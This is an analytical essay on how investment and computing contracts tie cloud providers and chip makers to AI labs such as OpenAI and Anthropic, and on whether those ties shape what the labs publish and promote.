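For years, OpenAI was much more tightly bound to one cloud provider than Anthropic is now. Microsoft invested from 2019 onwards, and for a long time it was OpenAI's only cloud provider and had the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through a cloud API. When OpenAI restructured into a more conventional company in October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right to match any rival's offer to supply computing, and OpenAI promised to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

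Amazon's February 2026 deal with OpenAI put pressure on the remaining exclusivity. Amazon wanted to sell OpenAI's technology on its own cloud, which was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's rights. In April, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms:

| | Before April 2026 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI may sell its products | Access through an API only on Microsoft's cloud | On any cloud, though new products normally reach Microsoft's first |
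| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of its revenue, reportedly 20% | The same share until 2030, up to a fixed total |

OpenAI now earns nothing when a customer buys its models through Microsoft, but Microsoft still gets about 20% of what customers spend directly with OpenAI, until these payments reach an agreed total. Microsoft therefore has more reason than before to steer customers to its own cloud, while OpenAI has more reason to send them elsewhere.

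OpenAI came out of the renegotiation more independent, even though it had already committed to $250 billion in purchases from Microsoft. It could offer Microsoft the clear licence and continuing share of revenue that Microsoft wanted, and Amazon had given it an alternative. Large commitments therefore don't necessarily leave a lab powerless, but OpenAI's bargaining position is unusual because few customers can offer a cloud provider a contract of that size.

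### One dollar around the loop

Critics call it circular financing when a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. They argue that this inflates demand, because the supplier's own money comes back as sales.

Suppose Amazon buys $1 of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic spends that dollar on Amazon's computing. Amazon records $1 of cloud revenue. If providing the computing costs Amazon 65 cents, a made-up figure, it also records 35 cents of operating profit and has in effect paid 65 cents for shares worth $1. If another investor later buys Anthropic's shares at twice the price, Amazon can record a further gain of $1, still without any payment from an outside customer.

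The loop adds to Amazon's sales only if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. In a shortage, Amazon could have rented them to another customer for the same dollar and kept the $1 it invested, so its shares in Anthropic would really have cost it $1.

Broadcom's arrangement is more circular, since no cash has to change hands between the two companies. Anthropic can pay the rent on its equipment with notes, which are promises to pay later, and under the contract, Broadcom may not provide the money in cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so one dollar of rent would grow to $1.56 after five years. At the 13% rate that applies in what the contract calls a "Breach Period", it would grow to $1.90. Broadcom still has to pay for the equipment in the meantime, and it gets its money back only if Anthropic gets the cash from customers or new investors.

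Anthropic doesn't have to use the notes. At 9%, it may well prefer to pay the rent from the money it raised in November.

One way to test the charge is to compare what suppliers have invested in the labs with what the labs must buy from them. Counting both paid and promised money, Amazon's investment in Anthropic equals 30% of Anthropic's minimum purchases from Amazon. The figure is 35% for Google and 34% for Broadcom, including its notes. Amazon's investment in OpenAI equals about 36% of OpenAI's purchases from Amazon, and the figure for Microsoft is about 5%. Oracle has the largest contract but no disclosed investment in OpenAI. Even if the labs spent every invested dollar with the company that provided it, most of the money for these contracts would have to come from elsewhere.

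This comparison understates how much supplier money matters in the early years, because suppliers invest first and the purchases are spread over a decade. The $18 billion that Amazon has already invested would pay for the first 20 months of its contract at $11.0 billion a year. Google's $33 billion would pay for two years of minimum purchases under its contract.

Defenders reply that outside customers now pay for the computing, and Anthropic's accounts for 2026 mostly support them. In the first nine months Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent about $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. In 2025 its cloud bill was about one and a half times its revenue, so investors paid a good part of it. Some of the 2026 revenue comes from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which buy Claude for their own use, and from startups spending venture capital. But these sources would have to supply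 an enormous amount, more than $14 billion, before revenue from other customers fell short of the computing and infrastructure costs. Anthropic also doesn't seem to be using supplier money to sell below cost, since serving its customers takes only about 15 cents of each dollar they pay.

The reply is weaker for computing that nobody has used yet. The $70.7 billion due in the next year is slightly more than Anthropic's third-quarter revenue projected over a full year, and Anthropic also has to pay salaries. Kahn reports that in June 2026 its customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly a hundredth of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Anthropic has been growing so fast that it may easily cover the difference. If growth stopped, the money would have to come from its cash and its investors, who include its suppliers.

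OpenAI is in a weaker position. If it pays Oracle $300 billion in equal parts over five years, that contract alone would cost $60 billion a year, more than the $50 billion of annualized revenue reported in October. So the claim that circular financing creates the demand for computing looks wrong for Anthropic's current use, plausible for both labs' future use, and strongest for OpenAI. The more accurate worry is probably that the labs and their suppliers are all betting on the same growth, and that suppliers have lent to, invested in and built for customers who would all be in trouble at once if it doesn't come.

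### How far cloud providers depend on two labs

OpenAI ($730.4 billion) and Anthropic ($671.5 billion) account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of AI computing contracts in AIStockWire's tally. Microsoft is the third-largest buyer, at $70.9 billion. The tally counts each contract at its full value, using the maximum where the lab may spend less. It covers large public contracts rather than all use of AI computing, so a company that builds its own data centres barely appears in it.

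Cloud providers' backlogs are a better measure of their dependence on AI labs, though the companies rarely name the customers involved. Amazon reported a cloud backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals about 19% of that, and OpenAI's contracts another 24%. The true share was a little lower because both labs had already used some of the capacity. Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion commercial backlog at the end of 2025. Oracle probably depends on OpenAI even more, since their contract was worth about $300 billion and Oracle's total backlog was $553 billion in early 2026.

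A cloud provider can survive losing part of its backlog, because it earns that revenue only as it delivers the computing. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle wouldn't have to return money, but it would be left with data centres and debts that it took on for one customer. Amazon and Microsoft have more customers who might take over the capacity. As sellers, all three companies have a strong interest in the labs staying solvent, including Oracle, which has no disclosed shares in them.

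### How a lab's share price becomes a cloud provider's profit

Amazon and Google also report gains when the AI labs they hold stakes in become more valuable. Under American accounting rules, a company with a small stake in a private firm usually raises the stake's recorded value when someone pays a higher price for similar shares. It counts the increase as profit, even though it receives no cash. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon recorded $62.9 billion of these gains on its stakes in private companies, chiefly Anthropic, between January and September 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion.

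Amazon records gains on its convertible loans to Anthropic under a different rule. They go into a separate part of its accounts, where they increase its recorded wealth but not its profit. Anthropic recorded the same rise in value as a loss. Cape Fear Advisors found that the two companies' valuations of the loans differed by $15.7 billion before the listing, which suggests how much the valuations depended on judgement.

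Amazon can now value its Anthropic shares at a market price, because they trade every day. At the offer price of $83, its shares were worth about $161 billion. Two days after the pricing, on 20 November, Anthropic closed at $88.91, which added about $11 billion to that value. That is as much as a year of Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon, which is revenue before Amazon's costs. A fall in the share price would reduce Amazon's reported profit in the same way.

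Microsoft accounts for OpenAI differently, recording a share of its profits and losses in its own results because its stake is large enough to give it significant influence. OpenAI's losses lowered Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and OpenAI's restructuring raised it by $7.6 billion the next quarter. Microsoft also publishes a profit figure that excludes these effects, which makes it easier for investors to see how its own business is doing.

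### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission has had the best access so far to information about these partnerships. In January 2024 it used its legal power to demand confidential documents from Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

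The staff found that the cloud providers obtained large financial stakes in the labs and, in some cases, a share of the labs' revenue. They also negotiated rights to be consulted on certain decisions, some control over others, and some degree of exclusivity. The contracts required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud services. The partnerships also gave the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information about the labs.

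The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to change provider and could leave competing labs short of computing or engineers. They presented these as risks to watch and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The report was about competition, so it offers little direct evidence on what labs publish. Its most relevant finding on publishing is that some providers had consultation and control rights, which could give them influence that can't be seen from the size of their stakes. The report covers contracts signed before 2025, and the companies have since rewritten most of the important ones. Lina Khan, who led the agency when the inquiry began, said in November 2026 that the stakes create the kind of conflicts regulators had worried about.

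The CMA, the British regulator that investigated the cloud market, asked the narrower legal question of whether each partnership amounted to a merger it could investigate. Under British law, a company can have "material influence" over another without owning a majority of the other's shares, if it can affect the other's commercial policy.

| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: no investigation | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
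| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no investigation | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: no investigation | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since gained control |

Of these authorities' decisions, the Microsoft one came closest to finding that a cloud provider could influence a lab's policy. It concerned commercial policy in general and didn't identify anything OpenAI had done differently as a result. In the Amazon case, the authority didn't decide whether there was influence, because it found the business too small to review. Anthropic has grown so much since then that the same reasoning might not apply to a new deal.

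In November 2024, after a court ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in online search, the Justice Department asked for an order forcing Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would lower the company's value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing the risk of unintended consequences, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Anthropic clearly took its investor's side in public, but its own financial interest is enough to explain why, without assuming that Google asked it to.

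## What would cloud providers and labs each gain from shaping what is said about AI?

Anthropic and Google wanted the same outcome in the dispute over Google's stake in Anthropic. A lab's statements are better evidence of its cloud provider's influence when the two want different things. It helps to identify in advance where their interests are likely to differ, because almost anything a company publishes can look self-serving in hindsight.

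The table lists predictions based on how each kind of firm makes money. Rented labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, buy most of their computing from other companies. Google DeepMind is the main example of a lab inside a cloud company.

| Claim | Chip sellers | Cloud providers | Rented labs | Labs inside cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is becoming much more capable | Gain | Gain | Gain | Gain |
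| AI needs far more computing | Gain | Gain as sellers of computing, lose as buyers of chips | Mixed: it attracts investors but raises rents | Mostly gain |
| New methods need less computing | Lose, unless use grows enough to compensate | Mixed | Gain if they alone have the method, lose if rivals can copy it | Mixed: cheaper to run, but the parent may rent out less |
| AI is harming people now | Lose a little | Lose if customers become cautious | Lose, unless the harm comes from a rival's model | Lose most, because the parent's other products may suffer |
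| AI could cause a catastrophe | Lose if governments restrict chips | Mostly lose | Unclear | Unclear, probably lose |

Claims of rising capability are nearly useless for detecting a cloud provider's influence, because everyone in the table gains from them. Claims about methods that need less computing are more promising, but whether a provider gains from them depends on how customers respond. If a method halves the computing each task needs, total demand for computing falls by half if customers run the same number of tasks, stays the same if they run twice as many, and doubles if they run four times as many.

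Catastrophic risk is the topic on which the incentives of a lab that rents its computing are hardest to predict. Warnings can make the lab's product seem powerful, and can lead to rules that a large lab can afford to follow and a small one can't. They can also frighten customers or bring limits on training.

A cloud provider's incentives also depend on whether it owns shares in a lab. Amazon has reason to prefer claims that favour Anthropic over claims that favour AI in general, because a modest change in Anthropic's share price can matter more to Amazon than a year of Anthropic's minimum payments. Nvidia sells to almost every lab, so it has less reason to care which one succeeds.

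### Why a chip owner may want models to be free

Suppose an insurer would pay up to $10 to have a batch of claims summarised. The job needs a model and one hour on an accelerator. If the lab charges $6 for the model, the accelerator's owner can charge at most $4, rather than the $10 it could charge if the model were free.

AI models and accelerators are complements, meaning that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. This gives Nvidia a good reason to give away its own Nemotron models and to welcome free models from other companies.

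Amazon's position is less clear, because it earns resale fees on paid models. Suppose it owns the accelerator in the example and keeps 35% of the lab's $6, or $2.10. If competition from other cloud providers holds the hourly rent at $4, Amazon earns $6.10 when the insurer uses the paid model and $4 when it uses the free one. If Amazon had no competitors, it could charge $10 with the free model and would prefer the insurer to use it. Free models are therefore most attractive to companies that face little competition in selling chips or computing and own little of any lab.

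### Claims that nobody can check

Now suppose the insurer asks the chip owner how many accelerators to rent. The number the insurer needs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The owner knows this number but would like the insurer to rent 10 more. If the insurer believed any number it heard, the owner would always add 10, so the insurer can't simply trust an exact number.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such "cheap talk", which costs nothing and can't be verified, can still carry rough information. If both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, the most informative conversation has only two messages. The owner says "few" if the insurer needs fewer than 30 accelerators and "many" if it needs more, and the insurer rents the middle of the range it is told, 15 or 65. An owner who knows that the insurer needs 20 would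 like it to rent 30, and honestly says "few" because 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is. But if the owner wanted the insurer to rent at least 25 more than it needed, nothing the owner said would carry any information.

Nobody can check for years whether the world will need a hundred times more accelerators. Nvidia would gain from people believing that forecast whether or not it was true, so listeners should learn little from hearing Nvidia make it. Listeners would learn more from a cloud provider that advised customers to rent less.

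In Crawford and Sobel's model, the insurer knows exactly how biased the owner is, so on average it isn't fooled. To gain from slanted claims, a company needs listeners who underestimate its interest in making them. Most readers of a lab's report know that the lab wants customers, but fewer may know that one of its largest shareholders rents out the computing that the lab says everyone will need.

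### Facts that a company can show or hide

Labs also publish test results, which outsiders can sometimes check. Suppose a lab has measured how often its model summarises a claim correctly, and any result from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The lab can show the insurer the result or withhold it, but can't fake it.

If the insurer assumed that a silent lab had an average result of 50%, every lab with a better result would publish. The silent labs would then average 25%, so those above 25% would publish too. The reasoning repeats until only the worst lab has nothing to gain from publishing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It implies that sceptical buyers can get labs to publish their results without a law, by treating silence as the worst possible news.

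Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when the buyer doesn't know whether the lab ran the test. Suppose half of all labs never ran it. A silent lab may be hiding a bad result or may have nothing to show, so the insurer averages over both possibilities. Labs then publish only results above 41%, and the insurer treats a silent lab as if its result were 41%. A lab with a result of 10% does much better by saying nothing. If only a tenth of labs had skipped the test, the cut-off would fall to 24%.

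Labs run far more tests than they publish, and outsiders rarely have a list of them. If a lab found that a small model did as well as a large one, it could leave that result out, and readers would have little reason to suspect this. The lab might also have an innocent reason for the omission, such as protecting a method from competitors. Drug trials had the same problem, and one response was to require researchers to register a trial before it began, so that others could see which results were missing. A similar register of AI tests would make it harder for any lab to withhold results unnoticed, whatever its ties to a cloud provider.

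### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 investors had to decide what cheaper methods were worth to each kind of company. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, free to download and close in ability to OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had put the final training run of V3, the model beneath R1, at $5.6 million. That assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and left out earlier research and experiments. A week later, on 27 January, American technology shares moved very unevenly:

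| Company | Change in share price | Main position in the market for AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17% | Sells chips |
| Broadcom | −17% | Helps design and supply chips |
| Oracle | −14% | Rents out computing, with a large construction plan |
| Alphabet | −4% | Rents out computing, designs chips and owns a lab |
| Microsoft | −2% | Rents out computing and owned a share of OpenAI |
| Amazon | About 0% | Rents out computing, designs chips and owned a share of Anthropic |
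| Meta | +2% | Buys chips for its own products and gave its models away |

Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Shares in companies that sell chips fell the most, the cloud providers that also buy chips were mostly spared, and Meta, which only buys them, rose slightly. This order fits the predictions quite well. OpenAI and Anthropic had no traded shares, so the day's share prices don't show how investors viewed labs that rent their computing.

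The 17% fall isn't a clean measure of what cheaper methods cost Nvidia, because investors were also reacting to a strong Chinese competitor and to share prices that were already high. By 27 January, DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure had been public for a month and R1 had been out for a week. The main change since then was how many people were talking about them. Companies that sell computing therefore have a reason to care about how widely people repeat a claim, as well as whether it is true.

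Companies selling computing responded quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!", referring to the economist William Stanley Jevons's 1865 argument that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Nvidia praised R1 and pointed out that running such models takes large numbers of its GPUs. Both companies would have wanted people to believe that more efficient AI would increase demand for computing, whether or not it was true, so their statements were weak evidence at the time.

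They turned out to be broadly right. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced a budget of about $75 billion for equipment and buildings in 2025, up from roughly $52 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and by early 2026 H100 rental prices were rising.

A large fall in the computing needed per task was followed a year later by a shortage of chips. This doesn't show that DeepSeek raised demand, since better models and agents arrived in the same period and demand might have grown even faster without more efficient methods. But the shortage gives cloud providers less reason to fear a paper on efficient methods than they had in January 2025. A neocloud with a loan payment due next quarter may still fear one, because it can't wait a year for use to catch up.

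### Cheap computing with an expectation of praise

Cloud providers have sometimes tried to write publicity commitments into their contracts with AI labs. In its first year OpenAI, then a small nonprofit, ran its research on Amazon's cloud under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to court filings described by GeekWire. As renewal approached in 2016, while Microsoft was offering an alternative, Sam Altman complained to his co-founder Elon Musk that Amazon had become difficult about the terms, "especially on marketing commits".

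*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains Microsoft's draft terms from 16 September 2016. OpenAI would pay $10 million for computing with a list price of $60 million over three years. In return, it would try out three Microsoft software products and "evangelize" them to researchers and developers. It would also promote Azure, Microsoft's cloud, as its preferred provider. The draft included a joint press release and a joint appearance by Altman and Nadella at a Microsoft event.

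Musk told Altman that a section of Microsoft's proposed deal with OpenAI "actually made me feel nauseous." Altman wrote that he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. Four days later, Musk's chief of staff, Sam Teller, described the new offer as "No evangelizing. No strings attached." Either side could leave at any time, and OpenAI would make a good-faith effort at its sole discretion. Musk agreed, provided Microsoft didn't use the deal in "active messaging."

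Teller also wrote that the deal was for "a full $50m". This was almost certainly the discount, though GeekWire took it in 2024 to be OpenAI's payment. In an internal Microsoft email that came out later, an executive wrote that OpenAI had agreed to pay $10 million for $60 million of services (PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*). Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years, which was in effect what it was willing to pay for whatever publicity, feedback and future business OpenAI would bring.

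OpenAI praised Azure anyway when it announced that November that Azure would be its primary cloud platform for AI. Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016) wrote in *OpenAI and Microsoft* that Azure "has impressed us". Microsoft published its own post the same day, listing OpenAI among the organisations already using its new GPU machines. The post's web address began with the words "choose Azure like OpenAI did", which looks a lot like the active messaging Musk had wanted to avoid.

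At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Nadella testified that Microsoft had discounted the computing in anticipation of promotional advantages, as Quartz (2026) reported. Microsoft evidently still expected promotion after the duty to promote Azure was dropped. OpenAI might have thanked any supplier that sold it computing at a sixth of the list price, so the announcement doesn't prove that OpenAI wrote anything it didn't believe. Microsoft doesn't seem to have gained much from the discount. In January 2018 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that the collaboration had brought the company little branding or marketing benefit.

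Microsoft also had views on which abilities OpenAI should show off. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat a top human player in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Altman then asked Nadella for help with five-player teams, which he expected to need about $300 million of computing at list prices. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, wrote that the marketing staff understood Nadella to mean "we don't want 'machines beating humans'". Zander still wanted to go ahead if Microsoft's loss was small enough to count as a marketing expense. The loss came to about $150 million more than the existing contract, and he called the deal a non-starter.

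Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, suggested that some of the Dota work focus on people and AI working together. He raised the idea with Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, but sensed little interest. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google's cloud instead.

This is a rare record of a cloud provider wanting a lab to present a different kind of ability, and it complicates the prediction that cloud providers gain from any claim of rising capability. Microsoft wanted AI to look both powerful and helpful, and a machine that defeated human champions looked only powerful. But Microsoft's preference didn't change what OpenAI did, because the deal had already failed over cost and another provider was available.

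The emails also show that a lab can influence its cloud provider. Scott worried that OpenAI would move to Amazon and "shit-talk us and Azure on the way out". A lab that researchers admire can hurt a supplier by criticising it in public, so Microsoft had a reason to treat even a small, unprofitable customer well.

### When a declaration could end a contract

In the later contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI, money and rights depended on a public claim that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves a lot of room to argue about which work counts and how much of it is "most".

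*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the published versions of the clause. The table combines them with the companies' own announcements.

| Date | Who or what decided that AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial licence, which covered only "pre-AGI technologies" |
| 2023 | A test of profit: systems able to generate about $100 billion for early investors | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
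| October 2025 | OpenAI, but an independent expert panel had to verify its declaration | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to research methods and OpenAI's payments to it |
| February 2026 | No change | No change |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The first version gave OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a strong reason to deny it. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as possible leverage over Microsoft, and that Microsoft had worried about a premature declaration.

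The 2023 test, which The Information reported in December 2024, made an early declaration much less plausible because it replaced a philosophical question with a financial one. The test still wasn't completely checkable. OpenAI's systems only had to be *able* to generate the profit, so the companies could have argued over a forecast. But OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in 2025 and would have had trouble persuading anyone that its systems could generate that profit.

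The October 2025 agreement gave an outside panel the decision on whether AGI had been reached, and made less depend on that decision. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would also end when AGI was reached.

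At the 20% rate given in Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI about $2.6 billion a year in those payments, based on its 2025 revenue. By autumn 2026, the saving would have been roughly $10 billion a year if the clause had survived that long.

The panel was a sensible answer to this conflict of interest, since its members wouldn't receive the money. But it could only verify a declaration OpenAI had already made. If OpenAI had a reason to stay silent, such as fear of new regulation, the contract gave the panel no stated power to make the declaration itself. Alex Heath, in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, thought the arrangement looked likely to lead to a nasty lawsuit.

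No panel ever had to rule on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement and made OpenAI's payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Heath concluded that OpenAI valued access to other hyperscalers' computing more than the right to declare AGI.

OpenAI never made the declaration, so the clause didn't produce a false claim of AGI. It may have made both companies more careful about using the term, but legal advice to avoid it would leave no public record. While the clause was in force, OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial stake in what they said about how close AGI was, and listeners had to take that into account. Since April 2026, such statements no longer affect what OpenAI owes Microsoft, but they can still affect what investors will pay for shares in either company.

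## Do commercial ties change what AI firms publish and promote?

Research that a company pays for tends to favour that company, a pattern called sponsorship bias. The best measurements of it come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The table gives its risk ratios, where 1 means no difference.

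| Outcome | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results showed that the product worked | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones did. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate for this ratio and low for the studies' conclusions. There were too few papers on harms to tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

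Sponsored studies didn't look worse on the usual quality checks, and they did better at hiding who was getting which treatment. A company can still improve its results by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by paying only for trials it expects to succeed. Choosing trials this way would raise the ratio even if every trial were fair, but it wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often.

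*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a newer study, examined trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. This is consistent with Cochrane's result, but the study can't show the full effect of sponsorship because it didn't include independent trials for comparison.

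### What carries over to AI

*Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains why researchers could compare more than 8,000 trials in this way. Most trial reports declare who paid for them, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to combine. AI papers are much less uniform, and a paper about how models reason has no obvious equivalent to "the drug worked".

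There is also almost no independent group to compare companies with. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, and universities produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A university can test a company's drug, but it can't afford to train its own version of Claude to check whether Anthropic described the original fairly.

Cloud providers are also one step further from the research than drug companies. Anthropic testing Claude resembles a drug company testing its own drug, while Amazon is more like a firm that supplies the drug's ingredients and owns part of the drug company. Cochrane's ratios don't measure whether that kind of supplier and part-owner influences the research.

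The mechanisms probably carry over, because most of them don't require fraud. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can keep unwelcome results private, fund researchers whose views already suit them, and choose study designs likely to give a convenient answer.

One example is the threshold for calling a result statistically significant. Researchers at Meta accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm when they looked for benefits to Facebook users' well-being. A later study conducted with Meta found that leaving the platform lowered votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The chance of a result that large without a real effect was 1.5%, but the researchers applied a correction that raised the figure to 7.6% and treated the result as not significant. The correction is standard when a study tests many outcomes, but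 even the corrected result would have passed the 10% threshold that Meta had used for benefits.

### What company researchers write about

Companies are involved in a large minority of AI papers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 28% had a company-affiliated author, rising to more than a third in 2024. Only 2.7% were written entirely by company authors. Bosten and Kleinberg reasonably define every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, though readers can at least see an employer's name at the top of a paper.

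Direct funding is less common. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share that acknowledged industry money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The share of joint papers by companies and universities has also fallen since about 2021, according to *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At least by these two measures, companies' presence at conferences stopped growing while they were building nearly all the leading models.

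Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. The funding itself may not be the cause, since companies may fund researchers who are already well known, and they also release software and data that other researchers use and cite. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and interpret it as explaining 13.3% of the variation, but a correlation of that size explains only about 2%.

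They also describe industry-funded research as insular because its papers cite other industry-funded papers 2 percentage points more than average. But papers with other funding, or none, exceed the average by even more when citing their own group.

The topics of company research are more revealing than its citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, and uses an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Each institution gets credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

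The study's main finding is that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses of AI products, compared with 6% of university papers. The next table breaks this down into the number of papers per thousand that mentioned each topic, calculated from the study's counts.

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
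| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and gaming of rewards | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Company researchers wrote about errors twice as often as academics did and about misinformation a third as often. Ordinary commercial motives could explain both differences. Errors annoy paying customers, so a company gains from fixing them, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't its customers. The two groups wrote about persuasion and flattery almost equally often, though one might expect companies to write least about those topics.

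The counts are small, however, with only eight company papers on misinformation, and they depend on keywords in titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the long reports that labs publish with new models, which contain much of their testing for risks like persuasion. Overall, company researchers wrote about safety and reliability more often, in 16% of their papers compared with 12% at the universities.

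These counts can't separate the effect of cloud ties from the effect of selling AI. Google and Microsoft rent out computing, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent it, and Meta builds it for its own use. Comparing the topics covered by these three kinds of company would be a simple test, but the published topic counts combine all five companies.

### What companies and researchers disclose

Readers can take a financial tie into account only if they know about it. Drug researchers usually have to declare theirs, but Bosten and Kleinberg found that the main association for language-processing research did not require a conflict-of-interest statement. They suggest adding a checkbox to the submission form.

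Many ties go undisclosed even in journals that require authors to declare competing interests. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors with recent links to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. 20% of the papers disclosed a link, but public records revealed one for 49%. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules seemed to require them to disclose.

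The study's definition of a tie is broad enough to include having co-written a paper with a company's employee, which many researchers wouldn't consider a conflict of interest. But ties were common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms themselves shape what people see. The study can't show whether companies steered researchers towards the first topic or supported people who already worked on it.

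Transparency about the models themselves got worse in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information, such as where training data came from and how much computing a model used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. Part of the drop comes from a harder test, which replaced some questions and raised the standard for others. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

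The index's scores don't differ in any obvious way between companies with different cloud ties, as they should if those ties made companies secretive. IBM, which runs a cloud business, scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Alibaba, which runs a much larger one, scored 26. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. DeepSeek, which has no American cloud investor, scored 32, and xAI, which had built much of its own computing capacity, scored 14.

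A company's customers seem to affect its transparency more than its cloud ties do. Among the thirteen companies scored, those that sell mainly to other businesses were far more open about data and computing than the rest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mostly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. Thirteen companies are too few to rule out a smaller effect of cloud ties.

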